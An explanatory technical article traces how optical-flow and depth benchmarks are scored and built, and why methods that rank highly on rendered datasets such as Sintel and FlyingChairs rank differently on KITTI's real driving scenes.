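# Why Optical-Flow and Depth Methods That Do Well on Synthetic Benchmarks Do Worse on Real Driving Images

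## How flow and depth are scored, and where the right answers come from

An optical flow method takes two consecutive video frames and estimates how far, and in which direction, each point in the picture has moved. A depth method estimates how far each point is from the camera. Driver assistance and robot navigation use both. Researchers compare methods on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of images with reference answers (the "ground truth") and an agreed score. Many benchmarks use computer-generated images because nobody can measure the answer at every pixel of real footage. Methods that do well on generated images often do worse on images from a real car, and sometimes the ranking of the methods changes too.

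### Flow, disparity and depth

Optical flow gives each pixel a displacement $(u, v)$, the number of pixels right and down that the same point has moved by the next frame. A point that goes from column 400, row 200 to column 412, row 205 has a flow of (12, 5) and has moved a distance of 13 pixels. When a camera drives past a parked car, a reflection in the door and the door itself cross the image at different speeds, so the correct flow depends on which motion is measured. *A Database and Evaluation Methodology for Optical Flow* (Baker, Scharstein and colleagues, 2009) scores most of its data against the motion of the surface, and the driving benchmarks do the same.

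Two images do not settle the flow by themselves. Most of the methods that Baker and colleagues surveyed start from the assumption that a point keeps its brightness from one frame to the next. For small motions this gives

$$I_x u + I_y v + I_t = 0,$$

where $I_x$, $I_y$ and $I_t$ are the rates at which brightness changes across the image, down the image and over time. That is one equation for two unknowns, so a method needs something more, typically a preference for smooth motion. Designers of older methods wrote this preference in by hand. A neural network acquires its preferences from training images, so the choice of those images matters a great deal.

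Stereo is an easier version of the same matching problem. Two cameras side by side take a picture at the same moment, and once software has lined the pictures up, a point can shift only along its own row. That shift is the disparity $d$. If $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$ the distance between the cameras (the baseline), then

$$\text{depth} = \frac{f \times B}{d}.$$

KITTI, the main real driving benchmark, was recorded from a station wagon carrying camera pairs about 54 cm apart, whose field of view implies a focal length of roughly 700 pixels. A disparity of 38 pixels then corresponds to a depth of about 10 m, and one of 7.6 pixels to about 50 m. Underestimating the disparity by one pixel changes the 10 m to 10.2 m, which hardly matters, but changes the 50 m to 57 m.

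A method that estimates depth from a single image has no second view to match, so it has to rely on cues such as perspective lines, the familiar sizes of objects and haze. These cues don't settle the overall scale, since a room and a well-made dollhouse can produce the same photograph. Eigen, Puhrsch and Fergus (2014), in *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network*, measured how much of the error comes from this ambiguity. When they corrected only the average (log) depth of each of their network's predictions on indoor scenes, the error fell from 0.28 to 0.22, so about a fifth of it was due to overall scale.

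For this reason some methods predict metric depth, in metres, while others predict relative depth, which is right only up to an unknown scale and often an unknown shift. Estimating metric depth also depends on the camera's focal length, since a long focal length makes a distant car look like a near one. *Depth Pro 2*, from Apple researchers (Hu, Mihajlovic and colleagues, 2026), predicts inverse depth divided by focal length. It takes the focal length from the image file's metadata, or from a separate small network if the metadata doesn't include it.

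### The usual scores

For flow, the end-point error (EPE) at a pixel is the straight-line distance between the predicted displacement and the true one $(u^*, v^*)$:

$$\text{EPE} = \sqrt{(u-u^*)^2 + (v-v^*)^2}.$$

If the true flow at a pixel is (12, 5) and the predicted flow is (9, 1), the error is $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$ pixels. The benchmark score is the average of this error over all scored pixels.

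KITTI's 2015 edition ranks flow methods by Fl-all, the percentage of pixels that are wrong. According to KITTI's *Scene Flow Evaluation 2015*, a pixel counts as correct if its error is below 3 pixels or below 5% of the true displacement, so a wrong pixel fails both tests. The 5% clause starts to matter for displacements above 60 pixels. Take four pixels with errors of 1, 2, 5 and 40 pixels, whose true displacements are 13, 13, 200 and 60 pixels. The error of 5 pixels passes, because 5% of 200 is 10. Only the last pixel fails, so Fl-all is 25%, while the average EPE is 12 pixels, nearly all of it from that one pixel. Two methods can therefore swap places depending on which score a table uses. Fl-all also cannot separate a method that is typically off by half a pixel from one that is off by two and a half. (WAUC, a newer score, combines many error thresholds for this reason.)

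KITTI splits Fl-all into background and foreground, which consists of moving vehicles. The top entry in its scene flow table, SEA-Flow3D + Monster, is wrong on 1.98% of background pixels, 5.30% of foreground pixels and 2.53% overall. The foreground must therefore make up about a sixth of the scored pixels, so the overall error rate mostly reflects performance on roads, walls and parked cars.

For depth, the most common score is AbsRel, the average of the absolute error divided by the true depth:

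$$\text{AbsRel} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{|\hat d_i - d_i|}{d_i},$$

with $\hat d_i$ the predicted and $d_i$ the true depth (here $d$ stands for depth, not disparity). Its usual companion, written $\delta_1$, is the share of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the truth, that is, with $\max(\hat d_i/d_i,\; d_i/\hat d_i) < 1.25$. Suppose one point lies at 20 m and a method puts it at 26 m, and another lies at 50 m and the method puts it at 45 m. The relative errors are 0.30 and 0.10, so AbsRel is 0.20. The ratios are 1.30 and 1.11, so $\delta_1$ is 50%.

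A few large errors can make a depth map look very poor by AbsRel and excellent by $\delta_1$. Suppose a method gets 99 of 100 pixels exactly right but gives the last pixel, on a thin post 2 m away, the background's depth of 102 m. AbsRel is then 0.50 and $\delta_1$ is 99%. $\delta_1$ also allows large errors at long range, so for an object at 50 m, any estimate between 40 m and 62.5 m counts as correct.

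When a method predicts only relative depth, evaluators first fit its predictions to the true depths. *OpenDepth* (2026), which adapts an image-editing model to depth, follows a typical procedure. It finds the multiplier and offset that bring each prediction closest to the true inverse depths, applies them, and then computes AbsRel and $\delta_1$. A prediction that puts everything at half its true distance has an AbsRel of 0.50 without this alignment and 0 with it. The alignment is reasonable for uses such as blurring the background of a photograph, but a car has no true depths to align to and would brake at the wrong moment if it relied on depths with the wrong scale.

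Published scores are therefore hard to compare. Wu, Nugent and colleagues (2025), in *Toward A Better Understanding of Monocular Depth Evaluation*, note that two papers can each report five to seven scores and share none, and that scores with the same name can use different alignments. They also distorted the true depth of 95 rendered scenes in controlled ways and measured how the scores changed. All the widely used scores changed very little when a smooth surface became bumpy, a defect that human judges easily noticed.

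### Answers from a renderer

A renderer is a program that turns a description of a three-dimensional scene into pictures. The description gives the position of every surface and of the camera in each frame, so the distance and motion of each pixel can be calculated without measurement error. In *A Naturalistic Open Source Movie for Optical Flow Evaluation* (2012), Butler, Wulff and colleagues did this with *Sintel*, an animated short film whose makers had released all their files. They modified Blender, the open-source 3D program used to make the film, to write out a motion vector for each pixel. They rendered the same scenes several times, including a "clean" version with shading and reflections and a "final" version that adds motion blur, defocus and fog.

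Training sets can be much cruder. *What Makes Good Synthetic Training Data for Learning Disparity and Optical Flow* (Mayer, Ilg and colleagues, 2018) describes how researchers made FlyingChairs by pasting pictures of chairs onto Flickr photographs and giving each chair and background a random shift, rotation and scaling. Since they chose the transformations, they knew the exact flow everywhere, even where a chair covers the background in the second image. FlyingThings3D uses 3D objects moving along random paths and provides depth and disparity as well as flow.

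This exactness depends on each pixel having one right answer, and film-makers don't design scenes that way. Butler and colleagues replaced the heroine's semi-transparent hair with opaque strands and left out transparency altogether. Eleven years later, Mehl, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2023) used another Blender film for *Spring* and kept the fine hair and grass, computing four answers per image pixel to handle the detail. They still had to remove dense clouds, for which Blender could not produce ground truth. They also switched off motion blur and depth of field while computing the ground truth, and calculated it separately for the sky.

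### Answers from a laser scanner

On real roads, depth is usually measured with lidar, a rotating laser scanner that measures the distance to separate points. The one on the KITTI car had 64 beams and a range of about 100 m, and it turned ten times a second. Uhrig, Schneider and colleagues (2017) found in *Sparsity Invariant CNNs* that a raw scan from a single turn covers only 4.0% of the pixels in the camera image.

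To get denser answers for the 2012 edition, Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun, in *Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?*, combined 11 laser scans for each image, taken from that frame, the five before it and the five after. Software aligned the scans by matching their 3D shapes, and the team projected the merged points into the image. They then removed by hand areas such as windows and fences, where the laser and camera can record different surfaces. They calculated disparity from the remaining points using the camera calibration. For flow, they projected the same 3D points into the next frame and recorded how far each one had shifted. They did not interpolate to fill the remaining gaps, so about half the pixels have an answer, and the missing pixels are not randomly distributed. The default error threshold is 3 pixels, which they chose to allow for almost all the calibration and laser errors.

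This method assumes that nothing moves except the car carrying the cameras, because a moving car smears when 11 scans are combined. The 2012 scenes are therefore static. For the 2015 edition, Menze and Geiger, in *Object Scene Flow for Autonomous Vehicles*, merged seven scans for the static surroundings, deleted the points on moving objects, and replaced each moving vehicle with the closest match from 16 computer models. They fitted the model to the laser points, a stereo estimate, and 5 to 10 correspondences that annotators had marked by hand on each vehicle. They masked out pedestrians and cyclists, whose bodies do not move rigidly. The ground truth on a moving car therefore comes partly from a fitted model. Menze and Geiger found it mostly accurate to 3 pixels but worse for very large motions, up to 500 pixels, at the image edges, and they added the 5% clause to allow for that.

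Single-image depth networks need far more than a few hundred training examples, too many to clean by hand, so Uhrig and colleagues automated the cleaning for 93,000 KITTI images. Stacking 11 laser scans covered 30.2% of the pixels, but 9.07% of those values were wrong under the 3-pixel-and-5% rule when checked against the hand-cleaned 2015 data. They then removed every laser point that disagreed strongly with a classical stereo method, which cut coverage to 16.1% and the share of wrong values to 0.31%.

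### The datasets

Most of the sizes below come from the overview by Mehl and colleagues, and the FlyingChairs count comes from the University of Freiburg's *Optical Flow Datasets* page. A "pair" is two consecutive frames.

| Dataset | Source | Size | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury (2007–2011) | Real and rendered | 12 training and 12 test sets | Small laboratory and computer-graphics scenes, mostly small motions |
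| Sintel (2012) | Rendered | 1,064 training and 564 test frames | Animated fantasy film with motions above 100 pixels |
| KITTI 2012 | Real | 194 training and 195 test pairs | Static streets and roads around Karlsruhe, Germany |
| KITTI 2015 | Real | 200 training and 200 test scenes | The same region, with moving vehicles |
| FlyingChairs (2015) | Rendered chairs on photographs | 22,872 pairs | Chairs sliding over unrelated backgrounds |
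| FlyingThings3D (2016) | Rendered | 24,084 pairs | Random objects flying through abstract 3D scenes |
| Virtual KITTI (2016) | Rendered | 21,210 pairs from 5 scenes | Imitations of KITTI streets |
| HD1K (2016) | Real | 1,074 pairs | Driving, at over five times KITTI's pixel count |
| VIPER (2017) | Rendered by a video game | 186,285 pairs | Driving |
| Spring (2023) | Rendered | 5,953 pairs from 47 scenes | Animated film with fine hair and grass |

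The real driving datasets are far smaller than the rendered ones. However, the rendered counts somewhat overstate how varied the data is, because consecutive frames of a film look much alike and all 21,210 of Virtual KITTI's pairs come from five scenes.

### Zero-shot, fine-tuned and hidden tests

A sentence such as "the network has an error of 5% on KITTI" can describe quite different experiments. Researchers call a flow network trained only on FlyingChairs and FlyingThings3D a C+T checkpoint. If they run it unchanged on KITTI 2015, the test is zero-shot, meaning the network has not trained on any KITTI images, and the score shows how well its training transfers. They can therefore use the 200 public training scenes for this test. If they first train the network further on some of those scenes, they are fine-tuning it, and a score on the remaining scenes shows how well it does after training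 on the same kind of road.

KITTI publishes the images of its 200 test scenes but withholds their ground truth. Researchers upload their results to a server, which computes the score. Since 2016, KITTI has allowed at most three submissions a month, which limits tuning by trial and error. Sintel also withholds its test answers, but anyone could rebuild them from the film's public files with enough effort, so Butler and colleagues slightly moved the camera and objects in two test sequences. An ordinary method's EPE rose only from 1.48 to 1.63 pixels on the altered versions, whereas submitting the answers for the unaltered film would give an EPE of 2.78.

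KITTI withholds the ground truth for its hidden scenes, but they come from the same car, with the same cameras, around the same city as its public ones, and most leading entries have been fine-tuned on the public scenes. Fine-tuning can greatly reduce error. Self-SuperFlow, a method that learns from stereo video without ground truth, has an Fl-all of 23.67% on the hidden scenes, and its fine-tuned version has 12.12%. A high rank on KITTI's leaderboard is therefore evidence of accuracy on roads like Karlsruhe's after training on similar images. Only a zero-shot score tests how well a method transfers from rendered images to real ones.

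A single-image depth network is called "zero-shot" on KITTI if it was not trained on KITTI images, but evaluators may still scale and shift its predictions to fit KITTI's lidar before computing AbsRel.

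## 2012: methods that led laboratory rankings are tested on the road

Until 2012, researchers judged stereo and flow methods largely by their place in two rankings hosted by Middlebury College. The stereo ranking grew out of a test bed in Scharstein and Szeliski's *A Taxonomy and Evaluation of Dense Two-Frame Stereo Correspondence Algorithms* (2002), which used images with hand-labelled ground truth. The flow ranking came from Baker and colleagues. Researchers designed the methods by hand, specifying what counted as a good match between two images and how smooth the answer should be, then adjusting a few parameters.

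Middlebury's flow benchmark was only partly synthetic. Its *Evaluation Datasets* lists eight scored test sequences. Three are rendered, one is a real stereo pair, and four show real objects carrying a hidden fluorescent pattern, which the team tracked to find the true motion. Only one pair of frames per sequence has ground truth, so the flow ranking was based on eight pairs. Motions reached 12 pixels in the real sequences and 35 in the rendered ones. By 2012 the ranking had 73 methods, and according to Butler and colleagues the leaders were so close that a small change on one sequence could reorder them.

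Cost-volume filtering was one of the methods that did well. In *Fast Cost-Volume Filtering for Visual Correspondence and Beyond*, Rhemann, Hosni and colleagues reported that it ranked ninth among more than 90 stereo methods, with an average error of 5.55%. With nearly the same parameters, it also ranked fourth or sixth among almost 40 flow methods, depending on the score, which they took as a sign of robustness. It had trouble with Yosemite, a rendered sequence with many untextured areas. They saw less of this trouble in natural high-resolution images, where areas that look uniform at first glance still contain usable detail.

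### The KITTI ranking of April 2012

Geiger and colleagues ran ten stereo methods and nine flow methods on road images. To choose the images, they kept only recordings of static surroundings, divided each image into 48 blocks, and computed the average disparity and flow in each block. They then sorted the images into 400 groups with similar values and took the most typical image from each. After they discarded badly lit scenes such as tunnels, 194 training pairs and 195 test pairs remained.

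The table gives the share of pixels whose estimates are off by more than 3 pixels. It counts only points that stay inside the picture in both images, which Geiger and colleagues called non-occluded.

| Place | Stereo method | Wrong pixels | Flow method | Wrong pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PCBP | 4.72% | TGV2CENSUS | 11.14% |
| 2 | ITGV | 6.31% | Horn–Schunck | 19.92% |
| 3 | OpenCV semi-global matching | 7.64% | LDOF | 21.86% |
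| 4 | ELAS | 8.24% | Classic+NL | 24.64% |
| 5 | SDM | 10.98% | DB-TV-L1 | 30.75% |
| 6 | GCSF | 12.06% | GCSF | 33.23% |
| 7 | GCS | 13.37% | HAOF | 35.76% |
| 8 | Cost-volume filtering | 19.96% | OpenCV block matching | 63.46% |
| 9 | OpenCV block matching | 25.39% | Pyramidal Lucas–Kanade | 65.74% |
| 10 | Graph cuts (GC+occ) | 33.50% | | |

Points that leave the picture make flow much harder to estimate, because driving forward moves the nearest parts of the scene out of view. Including those points raises the error of TGV2CENSUS to 18.42%, but that of PCBP only to 6.16%.

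Error rates also varied widely between scenes, which the averages don't show. PCBP got fewer than 1% of pixels wrong in its best image and 21% in its worst. The worst was an inner-city scene with an overexposed wall and a reflective camper van that hid part of the road.

### Why two stereo leaders fell behind

Cost-volume filtering and graph cuts ranked high on Middlebury but came eighth and last, respectively, on KITTI. Geiger and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the datasets. Middlebury's scenes are well textured and need a smaller range of candidate disparities, so a method gains most by drawing object boundaries accurately. Road scenes contain large areas with little or ambiguous texture, where sharp boundaries matter less.

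The way cost-volume filtering works makes this plausible. For every pixel and every candidate disparity, it computes how badly the left image matches the right image at that shift. For each candidate, it then averages these mismatches over the neighbouring pixels, giving more weight to those of similar colour. It picks the candidate with the lowest average. The averaging largely stops at colour edges, so object outlines come out crisp. But with the settings Rhemann and colleagues used, the neighbourhood is only 37 pixels wide. Inside a larger stretch of blank wall or asphalt, all candidates match about equally well, so noise determines which one the method picks.

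Slanted surfaces cause another problem. Averaging the costs of one candidate makes sense if the neighbouring pixels share one disparity, as they do on a surface that faces the camera. A road does not face the camera. If the camera is at height $h$ above a flat road, a road point at distance $Z$ appears $fh/Z$ pixels below the horizon and has a disparity of $fB/Z$. The disparity therefore grows with each image row by

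$$\frac{fB/Z}{fh/Z} = \frac{B}{h}.$$

With cameras 54 cm apart and about 1.65 m above the road, the road's true disparity changes by a third of a pixel per row. Across a neighbourhood 37 pixels high, it changes by about 12 pixels, four times the error threshold.

The graph-cut method works on the whole image at once, searching for the disparity map with the lowest total cost, which includes a penalty wherever neighbouring pixels have different disparities. This penalty suits scenes with a few objects facing the camera. On a road, the disparity changes by a pixel about every third row across the full width of the image, so the penalty favours a few broad steps over the true slope.

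Cost-volume filtering may also have done worse because Rhemann and colleagues had designed it to use colour, while the test concentrated on greyscale images. Geiger and colleagues made that choice because their greyscale cameras gave better image quality. They did not measure how much it affected the method's results.

### Motions of more than 100 pixels

The main difficulty for flow was the size of the motions. The KITTI car's cameras took ten pictures a second, and the car moved up to 2.8 m between them. At that speed, a point on the road 10 m ahead and 4 m to the side shifts by about 118 pixels between frames, while a point 50 m ahead shifts by fewer than 4. Geiger and colleagues showed that the leading flow method, TGV2CENSUS, had under 1% errors on its best image, where motions reached 55 pixels, and 59% on its worst, where motions reached 176 pixels and most of the errors were on the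 road close to the car.

Most of these methods handle large motions by coarse-to-fine search, because the brightness equation in the previous section holds only for small motions. They shrink both images repeatedly, estimate the flow in the smallest version, then enlarge that estimate and correct it at each larger size. Halving a KITTI image of 1240 by 376 pixels four times leaves about 78 by 24 pixels, but a motion of 176 pixels is still 11 pixels long. Three more halvings would shorten it to 1.4 pixels, but the image would be only 3 pixels high, and the fine texture of asphalt would have disappeared long before that. Geiger and colleagues observed that the coarse levels lack the texture needed to estimate flow, and that none of the methods handled the largest motions reliably.

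### How much the ranking proves

Geiger and colleagues measured each method's error and ranked the methods. They conjectured that the methods did worse on roads because their assumptions fail there and because their designers had overfitted to a small set of images. No experiment varied texture, slant or speed separately, so the ranking cannot show how much each contributed. The overfitting explanation is consistent with Middlebury's use of only eight image pairs to score flow. *MPI Sintel Flow*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the same danger for flow benchmarks in general, with new methods late in a benchmark's life improving only marginally or overfitting to its test images.

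According to the KITTI paper's abstract, high-ranking Middlebury methods performed "below average" on real images. This is true of the two stereo methods but less true of optical flow, where Classic+NL, ranked 13th on Middlebury, came fourth of nine with an error well below the average of 34%.

Urtasun, one of the benchmark's three creators, co-wrote PCBP, and she and Geiger co-wrote ELAS, which came fourth. These methods may have ranked well because their ideas suit road scenes better, or because their designers knew road images better. A comparison of 19 entries can't show which.

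The scenes also covered a narrow range of conditions. All were static and came from one city and its surroundings, and the selection had excluded the worst lighting. Several of the stereo methods produced estimates at only 50–65% of pixels, and Geiger and colleagues filled in the rest by interpolation, so their scores partly measure the interpolation.

### Sintel: a rendered test from the same year

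In 2012, Butler and colleagues also published a benchmark made from the film *Sintel*. They argued that a realistic film was possibly the best available source of ground truth, because no sensor measures optical flow directly in natural scenes and labelling it by hand is slow and inaccurate. The benchmark had motions of well over 100 pixels and about 100 times as many frames with ground truth as Middlebury.

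To check that the film resembled real footage, they collected 49 "lookalike" clips with similar content from feature films, television and amateur video, and compared image statistics. Sintel's brightness distribution was closer to the lookalikes' than Middlebury's was (a divergence of 0.058 against 0.176, where 0 means identical). Sintel was also closer in how often brightness jumps sharply between neighbouring pixels.

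Their comparison of motion is weaker evidence. The real clips had no ground truth, so they compared flow estimates for all the footage from a fast version of Classic+NL, which was off by about 10 pixels on average on Sintel's own test frames. They also warned that the film breaks physical laws in places, with some objects passing through each other and the heroine's head having its own lighting. They claimed only that methods which succeed on Sintel are likely to be useful on a fairly rich class of natural films. The real clips fell into six groups, including caves, bamboo and a snowfight, but none showed driving, so the comparison gives little reason to expect those methods to be useful on the road.

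Methods with an EPE of 0.5 pixels or less on Middlebury had an EPE of about 10 on Sintel. Most of the error came from fast motion. In Sintel's "final" version, Classic+NL had an EPE of 1.11 pixels where the true motion was below 10 pixels per frame, and 60.31 where it was above 40. Blur, fog and the other effects of the final version made much less difference, raising Classic+NL's overall EPE from 7.99 to 9.18.

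Three flow methods appear in both the KITTI and the Sintel experiments: Classic+NL, then a good modern method; LDOF, designed for large displacements; and Horn–Schunck, a 1981 method that both teams ran in the same modern reimplementation. The Middlebury ranks come from Butler and colleagues.

| Method | Middlebury rank | Sintel final, EPE | Sintel final, EPE for motions above 40 pixels | KITTI 2012, wrong non-occluded pixels |
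|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic+NL | 13 | 9.18 | 60.31 | 24.64% |
| LDOF | 50 | 9.15 | 57.33 | 21.86% |
| Horn–Schunck | 67 | 9.64 | 58.29 | 19.92% |

The three methods rank in exactly the opposite order on KITTI from their order on Middlebury. On Sintel they are nearly level overall, and Classic+NL is the worst of them on fast motion. Three methods are too few to establish a pattern, but the table suggests that the difference between rendered and real images does not fully explain the reversal. Classic+NL leads on Middlebury, where most test sequences are real, but loses most of that lead on Sintel, which is entirely rendered. Sintel and KITTI both contain large motions, which Middlebury mostly lacks.

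### KITTI 2015 adds moving cars

In the 2012 scenes, only the camera moved, so a single camera motion explained the flow everywhere. This no longer held in the 2015 edition, for which Menze and Geiger chose 400 scenes with moving vehicles. Two older methods were tested on both editions. Among all pixels with ground truth, the share that was wrong rose from 31.31% in 2012 to 40.15% in 2015 for LDOF, and from 41.74% to 47.00% for GCSF. The 5% clause makes the 2015 rule more lenient, so the scoring does not explain the increase.

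The new scenes were harder for LDOF even where nothing moved, so moving cars do not fully explain the drop in accuracy either. LDOF was wrong on 41.07% of background pixels and 35.52% of pixels on moving vehicles.

Cars mattered for the most accurate methods. Menze and Geiger's own method had the lowest flow error in their comparison, 8.37%, with the next best at 14.39% and the worst at 49.64%. It divides the scene into small flat patches and assigns each patch to one of at most five rigid objects, counting the static background as one. It was wrong on 5.62% of background pixels and 22.18% of vehicle pixels. Vehicles covered about a sixth of the scored pixels but accounted for about 44% of its errors. A likely reason is that the method can use the whole picture to estimate the camera's motion, but only the few pixels a car covers to estimate that car's motion.

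On the static scenes of 2012, the same method had a flow error of 3.47%, less than a third of the 11.14% that had led the table three years earlier. This supports the view of Geiger and colleagues that flow methods needed more prior knowledge of the world. However, the comparison is not quite like for like, because the newer method uses two stereo pairs while an ordinary flow method uses two single images. The newer method was also slow, taking 50 minutes per scene.

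The 2015 figures are slightly too high. According to KITTI's *Stereo Evaluation 2015*, all errors fell a little in March 2017, when the benchmark's maintainers corrected small mistakes in the flow ground truth for moving vehicles.

On some scenes, every method that Menze and Geiger tried failed, mostly because cars moved fast close to the camera or surfaces were textureless or reflective. They conjectured that methods would need more expressive prior assumptions to handle these scenes. Neural networks soon made it possible to learn such assumptions from rendered images.

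## Networks trained on rendered images meet real roads, from 2015

In 2015, Dosovitskiy and colleagues published FlowNet, the first neural network that took two images and produced a flow for every pixel. Trained on FlyingChairs, it ran in real time but was less accurate than the best hand-designed methods. PWC-Net, described in *Models Matter, So Does Training* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2018), was the first network of this kind to beat every published method on both Sintel final and KITTI 2015, after fine-tuning on images from both benchmarks. Without fine-tuning, after training only on FlyingChairs and FlyingThings3D, it got 33.7% of KITTI's pixels wrong.

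### How a matching network works

A flow network first turns each image into a grid of features, which are lists of numbers that each summarise the patch around one position. Training adjusts the network so that patches showing the same point get similar lists. Hand-designed methods often compared brightness directly, but brightness changes when a shadow passes, so Sun and colleagues replaced the raw images with learned features.

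The network then fills in a table of similarities, usually called the cost volume. For a position $x_1$ in the first image and a candidate $x_2$ in the second, the entry is

$$c(x_1, x_2) = \frac{1}{N}\, f_1(x_1) \cdot f_2(x_2),$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two feature lists and $N$ is their length. If the list for a patch of lane marking is (2, 0, 1), a candidate with (2, 1, 1) scores 5/3 and a candidate with (0, 2, 0) scores 0.

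The table alone is rarely enough to determine the flow, because many patches of asphalt score almost equally and a point that disappears behind a van has no true match. Networks therefore refine a rough estimate, and the main designs differ in how they do it.

PWC-Net keeps the coarse-to-fine search of the older methods but runs it on learned features at six scales. At each scale, it shifts the second image's features back by the previous estimate and searches a small range for the remaining motion. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2022) point out in *FlowFormer* that such networks tend to miss small, fast objects, which vanish at the coarse scales.

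RAFT, which Teed and Deng published in 2020, builds a table of similarities between every position in one image and every position in the other, at an eighth of the original resolution. A KITTI image of 1240 by 376 pixels becomes 155 by 47 positions, or 7,285, so the table has about 53 million entries. Starting from a flow of zero, RAFT looks up the similarities in a small window around its current estimate, computes a correction, adds it, and repeats, usually for 32 repetitions at test time.

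GMFlow (2022) gets its first estimate in a single step. It converts the similarities for each position into probabilities $p$ that add up to 1, and takes the average candidate position, weighted by those probabilities:

$$\text{flow}(x_1) = \sum_{x_2} p(x_2 \mid x_1)\, x_2 \; - \; x_1.$$

If a patch in column 20 of the one-eighth-resolution grid has two candidate matches, in columns 24 and 26, each with a probability of 0.5, the average is column 25. The estimated movement is then 5 columns, or 40 pixels at full resolution. GMFlow then smooths the result by adjusting the flow at each position using the flow at similar-looking positions in the same image. An optional stage refines it at higher resolution.

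### Rendered training images and the standard schedule

During training, a program compares the network's successive estimates $V_1, \dots, V_N$ with the true flow $V^*$ and adjusts the network to reduce

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma^{\,N-i} \, |V_i - V^*|.$$

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set $\gamma$ to 0.9 in *MegaFlow*, so errors in the last estimate count most. Computing this loss requires the true flow at a great many pixels, which renderers supply but real footage doesn't. KITTI 2015 has only 200 public pairs, and the fluorescent patterns used to measure flow for Middlebury work only in a laboratory. Hand-labelling is also slow. Reijalt, Gielisse and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Real-World Generalisability of Optical Flow Models* that an annotator needs several hours to track even tens of points through a few seconds of video.

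Networks are usually trained first on simple rendered scenes and last on the target benchmark. The table gives the number of training steps in three versions of this schedule, where one step is one adjustment of the network after a small batch of examples. The figures come from Huang and colleagues, *Rethinking Dense Optical Flow without Test-Time Scaling* (Chanda and Kumar, 2026), whose network is called TTSFlow, and *FlowIt* (2026).

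| Training images | FlowFormer | TTSFlow | FlowIt |
|---|---|---|---|
| TartanAir (rendered) | none | none | 300,000 |
| FlyingChairs | 120,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| FlyingThings3D | 120,000 | 800,000 | 120,000 |
| FlyingThings3D, Sintel, KITTI and HD1K mixed | 120,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| KITTI 2015 only | 50,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 |

The zero-shot scores come from the C+T checkpoint, after the FlyingThings3D stage. The C+T label is loose, since comparison tables list FlowIt and MegaFlow, which also trained on TartanAir, beside networks that did not.

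Details of the training schedule can matter as much as the network. Sun and colleagues retrained FlowNetC, one of the two original FlowNet designs, with PWC-Net's schedule. It became 56% more accurate on Sintel final and overtook FlowNet2, a much larger network that contains FlowNetC. They also found a bug that had loaded 22% of PWC-Net's training data incorrectly. Fixing it improved the KITTI scores by about 20% with no change to the network.

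Many recent networks have trained on no real flow but start from an image network pretrained on huge collections of real photographs for other purposes. This helps on KITTI. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a 12-layer version of MegaFlow had an Fl-all of 19.8% when its transformer layers started from scratch and 14.4% when they started from pretrained weights. A "zero-shot" score in 2026 therefore means that the network trained on no flow labels from KITTI, not necessarily that it trained only on rendered images.

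### Zero-shot scores from 2017 to 2026

The scores below come from the comparisons in *FlowIt* and *MegaFlow*, and from *Dense Flow from Adaptive Correspondence*, where Hsieh and Yu (2026) present their network FATE. All are for two input frames. The KITTI columns cover the 200 public scenes of the 2015 edition.

| Network | Year | Sintel clean, EPE | Sintel final, EPE | KITTI, EPE | KITTI, Fl-all |
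|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 2017 | 2.02 | 3.14 | 10.10 | 30.4% |
| PWC-Net | 2018 | 2.55 | 3.93 | 10.40 | 33.7% |
| RAFT | 2020 | 1.43 | 2.71 | 5.04 | 17.4% |
| GMFlow | 2022 | 1.08 | 2.48 | 11.20 | 28.7% |
| FlowFormer | 2022 | 1.01 | 2.40 | 4.09 | 14.7% |
| SEA-RAFT (L) | 2024 | 1.19 | 4.11 | 3.62 | 12.9% |
| DPFlow | 2025 | 1.02 | 2.26 | 3.37 | 11.1% |
| WAFT (Twins) | 2025 | 1.02 | 2.46 | 2.98 | 9.9% |
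| FlowIt (S) | 2026 | 0.90 | 2.18 | 4.81 | 17.3% |
| FlowIt (XL) | 2026 | 0.77 | 2.04 | 2.87 | 11.2% |
| MegaFlow | 2026 | 0.89 | 2.07 | 3.00 | 10.6% |
| FATE | 2026 | 1.03 | 2.10 | 3.11 | 11.9% |

WAFT (Twins), which has no similarity table and instead shifts the second image's features by its current flow estimate, has the lowest Fl-all. Hsieh and Yu write that FATE has the lowest zero-shot KITTI EPE among the methods they compare. That is true of their table, but the table includes only a weaker version of WAFT and leaves out FlowIt and MegaFlow. However, FATE reached its EPE of 3.11 without training on TartanAir, while FlowIt and MegaFlow both trained on it.

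RAFT's EPEs on different datasets are not directly comparable. Its EPE is 1.43 on Sintel clean and 5.04 on KITTI, which would suggest that it does three and a half times worse on real roads. But its EPE is 4.25 on held-out pairs from FlyingThings3D, the kind of image it had just trained on, so the same comparison would suggest that it does three times worse on images like its training data than on Sintel, which it had never trained on.

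The explanation is the size of the motions. Chanda and Kumar's breakdown of RAFT's errors on Sintel clean gives an EPE of 0.33 pixels where the true motion is below 10 pixels and 9.04 where it is above 40. In a dataset with only these two kinds of pixel, RAFT's EPE would be 0.77 if 5% of the pixels moved fast and 2.07 if 20% did, even though its accuracy on each kind would be the same. Fl-all adjusts for motion size only at displacements above 60 pixels.

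Comparing results within a column is safer, as is comparing proportional changes over time. In the eight years from PWC-Net to FlowIt (XL), EPE fell by 70% on the clean version of Sintel, a rendered film, and Fl-all fell by 67% on KITTI's real roads. The ranking of individual networks has been much less stable.

### Where the rankings reverse

GMFlow beats RAFT on both versions of Sintel but does much worse on KITTI. Its published KITTI error is 23.4% for the version with refinement and 28.7% in Zhang and colleagues' table, compared with 17.4% for RAFT.

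A likely cause is GMFlow's averaging step. A weighted average of positions in the second image always lies inside that image, so this step cannot represent the motion of a point that has left the picture. GMFlow has to fill in such motions from similar-looking pixels elsewhere, and these motions are among the largest in driving scenes. Scores on KITTI's hidden scenes after fine-tuning fit this explanation. Among points visible in both images, GMFlow gets 3.80% wrong and RAFT 3.07%, but over all points GMFlow gets 9.32% wrong and RAFT 5.10%.

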